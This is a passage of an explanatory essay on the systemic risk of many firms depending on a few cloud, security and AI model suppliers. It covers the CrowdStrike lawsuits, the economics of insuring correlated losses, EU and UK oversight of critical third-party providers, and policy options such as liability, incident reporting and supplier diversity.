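| Shareholders acting for the company, against its officers and directors | They breached their duties | Courts dismissed the remaining suits in March and April 2026 |
| Airline passengers, against CrowdStrike | Negligence and public nuisance | A judge dismissed the suit in June 2025, and an appeal failed in May 2026 |
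| Airline passengers, against Delta | Delta wrongly refused full refunds | A judge let the case go ahead |

The Fifth Circuit appeals court's decision in the passengers' case, *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), consists of the word "affirmed" and a reference to a court rule. It gives no reasons, so it offers little guidance on whether people harmed by a future upstream fault could sue a supplier they have never dealt with. So far, passengers have had more success against Delta, the airline that sold them their tickets. If Delta has to pay them, it will have to try to recover the money from CrowdStrike.

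### Why simultaneous losses are hard to insure

Insurance works best when few customers make claims in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million to a software fault. The insurer would pay $10 million a year on average. If the faults are independent, $20 million is enough to cover the claims in nearly every year.

If all 1,000 companies depend on one supplier and fail together, the insurer still pays an average of $10 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. It therefore needs constant access to $1 billion. If investors want 5% a year for putting their money at risk, each company's premium rises from about $10,500 to nearly $60,000, although its own risk hasn't changed. Many companies would refuse to pay that. The insurer could keep the price down by limiting what it pays for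 any single event, but customers would then have little cover when a shared supplier fails.

Insurers can usually spread risk by covering customers in different industries and countries. That helps less here, because a hospital in Texas and a bank in Sydney may use the same model. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, can spread the risk further by also covering unrelated disasters such as hurricanes. But both need to know which customers share a supplier, and customers often don't know that themselves.

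Large companies often buy cover in layers from several insurers, which limits each insurer's loss on one customer. But a common fault can trigger the same layer for hundreds of customers at once. Layers also lead to disputes about whether a loss was large enough to reach a given layer. After an earlier outage at Southwest Airlines, the insurer Liberty refused to pay from a $10 million layer that covered losses above $50 million. A court sided with Southwest in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring.

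United Airlines is in a similar dispute over the CrowdStrike crash. Its cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owes the airline nothing because third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer has a financial interest in making that claim, but if the claim is true, at least one large customer bore less of the loss than Delta says it bore itself.

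### Regulators' lists of critical suppliers

Financial regulators have done more than other regulators to supervise shared suppliers. They used to rely mainly on rules for banks and insurers, but a bank can't inspect a cloud company very thoroughly, and it would be wasteful for thousands of banks to inspect the same company separately.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets regulators directly oversee the most important technology suppliers. Financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and regulators used these to find the suppliers that many firms depend on, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The first list named 19 companies. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists,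 according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

These suppliers face annual risk analyses, reporting duties and on-site inspections. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* puts the EU authorities' team at about 30 supervisors, or between one and two per supplier. Staff from national regulators join the inspections. That is enough people to ask whether a company stages its releases and tests its recovery plans, but not to review the thousands of changes it makes.

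The list came out on 18 November 2025, the day Cloudflare's failure took down ChatGPT and Claude. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) cited outages that day as a sign of how much financial firms depend on their suppliers' suppliers. It said some companies missing from the list arguably met the criteria, and suggested regulators could reach them by checking how the listed companies manage subcontractors.

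Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". Its rules took effect in January 2025, but they apply to a company only once the Treasury designates it, and the Treasury designated none for the first 18 months. In April 2026 Meg Hillier, who chairs Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused while we remain vulnerable", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The committee had recommended designating both AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026).

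The Treasury then designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on who should pay for the oversight (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

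None of the nine mainly develops AI models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and TLT's account of the EU list mentions no such company either. Google and Microsoft do sell AI models, and Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their clouds. But British oversight covers only the specific services that many financial firms rely on, so designating a cloud business doesn't necessarily bring the models it sells under supervision. A bank that calls Anthropic's own API is using a supplier that hasn't been designated at all. Under DORA, a supplier that regulators have not listed can apply to join the list, but it has little reason to volunteer for inspections unless its customers demand it.

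Both regimes exist to protect the financial system. Hospitals and airlines may still benefit, since a cloud company that improves its recovery plans for banks will probably use some of the same systems for its other customers.

### Warnings about dependence on AI models

The Bank of England has been watching AI suppliers for several years. In its 2024 survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the three most common suppliers made up 44% of the model providers that firms named, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. Trout and colleagues estimate that three companies supply more than 80% of AI deployments, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the survey covers only British finance, counts how often firms named each supplier and is two years older.

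In the 2026 survey, 53% of the systems that firms rated most important used suppliers' AI, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built. For bought systems, 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. These offer weak protection if the contract covers 1% of a loss and the supplier can't detect its own silent changes.

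Firms expect the problem to grow. In the survey, 40% rated dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% gave it that rating when looking one to three years ahead. The survey doesn't show how many of the important systems rely on the same few models, which a regulator would need to know to judge the risk of a simultaneous failure.

The Bank of England has warned that the growing concentration of AI-related cloud services, models and data needs careful examination, according to MLex's *Bank of England sounds warning over concentration in AI-related services*. In its 2026 reply to the Treasury Committee, the Bank said that an advisory group it set up with the FCA in May 2025 was working on the risks of relying on a few outside model providers. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, warned that one fault at a widely used supplier can "reverberate across the financial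 system".

### What should change

Some people would leave most of this to contracts and competition. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, argues that British finance doesn't need to own its technology as long as it has control and choice. Contracts can suit customers with very different needs. A bank may want to pay for notice periods and spare capacity that a recipe chatbot doesn't need. A supplier that crashes its customers' computers also has to work hard to keep their business, and CrowdStrike began releasing its data files in stages without a court order. But a small customer can't negotiate with a large AI company, and no customer can tell which of two suppliers is more independent if both keep their data centres secret. Contracts also leave out people such as Delta's passengers, who had no say in which security software the airline used.

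Stricter liability would make suppliers take those losses into account, and only they can test a change before it goes out. In the earlier example, a supplier would pay for the $5 million of testing once it bore a little over 5% of the losses, so the law wouldn't have to make it cover all of them. A court could lift the cap only when a supplier had skipped a basic precaution, such as trying a change on a few machines first.

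The main danger of going further is that one mistake could bankrupt a supplier. Smaller suppliers might leave the market or fail to find insurance, making customers even more dependent on the largest ones. Suppliers might also delay urgent security fixes, and customers who expected full compensation would have less reason to prepare. Customers would still find it difficult to recover losses from silent changes, because they have to prove both that the model got worse and that this caused the loss.

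Governments could instead require suppliers to report serious incidents and disclose the facilities they share with rivals. Status reports rarely give a cause. More than two months after Claude and Grok failed together on 3 September 2026, customers still couldn't tell whether a data centre in Memphis was responsible. Mandatory reports would help other suppliers avoid repeating a fault and help insurers judge which customers might fail together.

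A public map of shared facilities would also help attackers, but suppliers could give the full map to a regulator and tell customers only whether two services share a critical facility. DORA's contract registers already provide part of the information. Defining incidents by hours of downtime alone would be too narrow, since it would have excluded both the sycophancy update and Anthropic's serving bugs. Suppliers would also have to report material changes in a model's answers, including those they discovered weeks later.

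The most demanding proposal is to require important services to use more than one model or cloud. Companies have too little reason to do this on their own, because each gets only part of the benefit of preventing an industry-wide failure. The payments company Form3 already runs its services on several clouds at the same time. A second provider can remove most of a service's downtime even if the two share some causes of failure.

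A diversity requirement would make every company test and maintain two systems, and some would have to send part of their work to a weaker model. Companies could also satisfy the rule on paper by using two models that run in the same building. The requirement makes little sense until regulators know what the suppliers share. Even then, it is probably worth the cost only for services such as payments or emergency calls, where a few hours without any provider would do serious harm.
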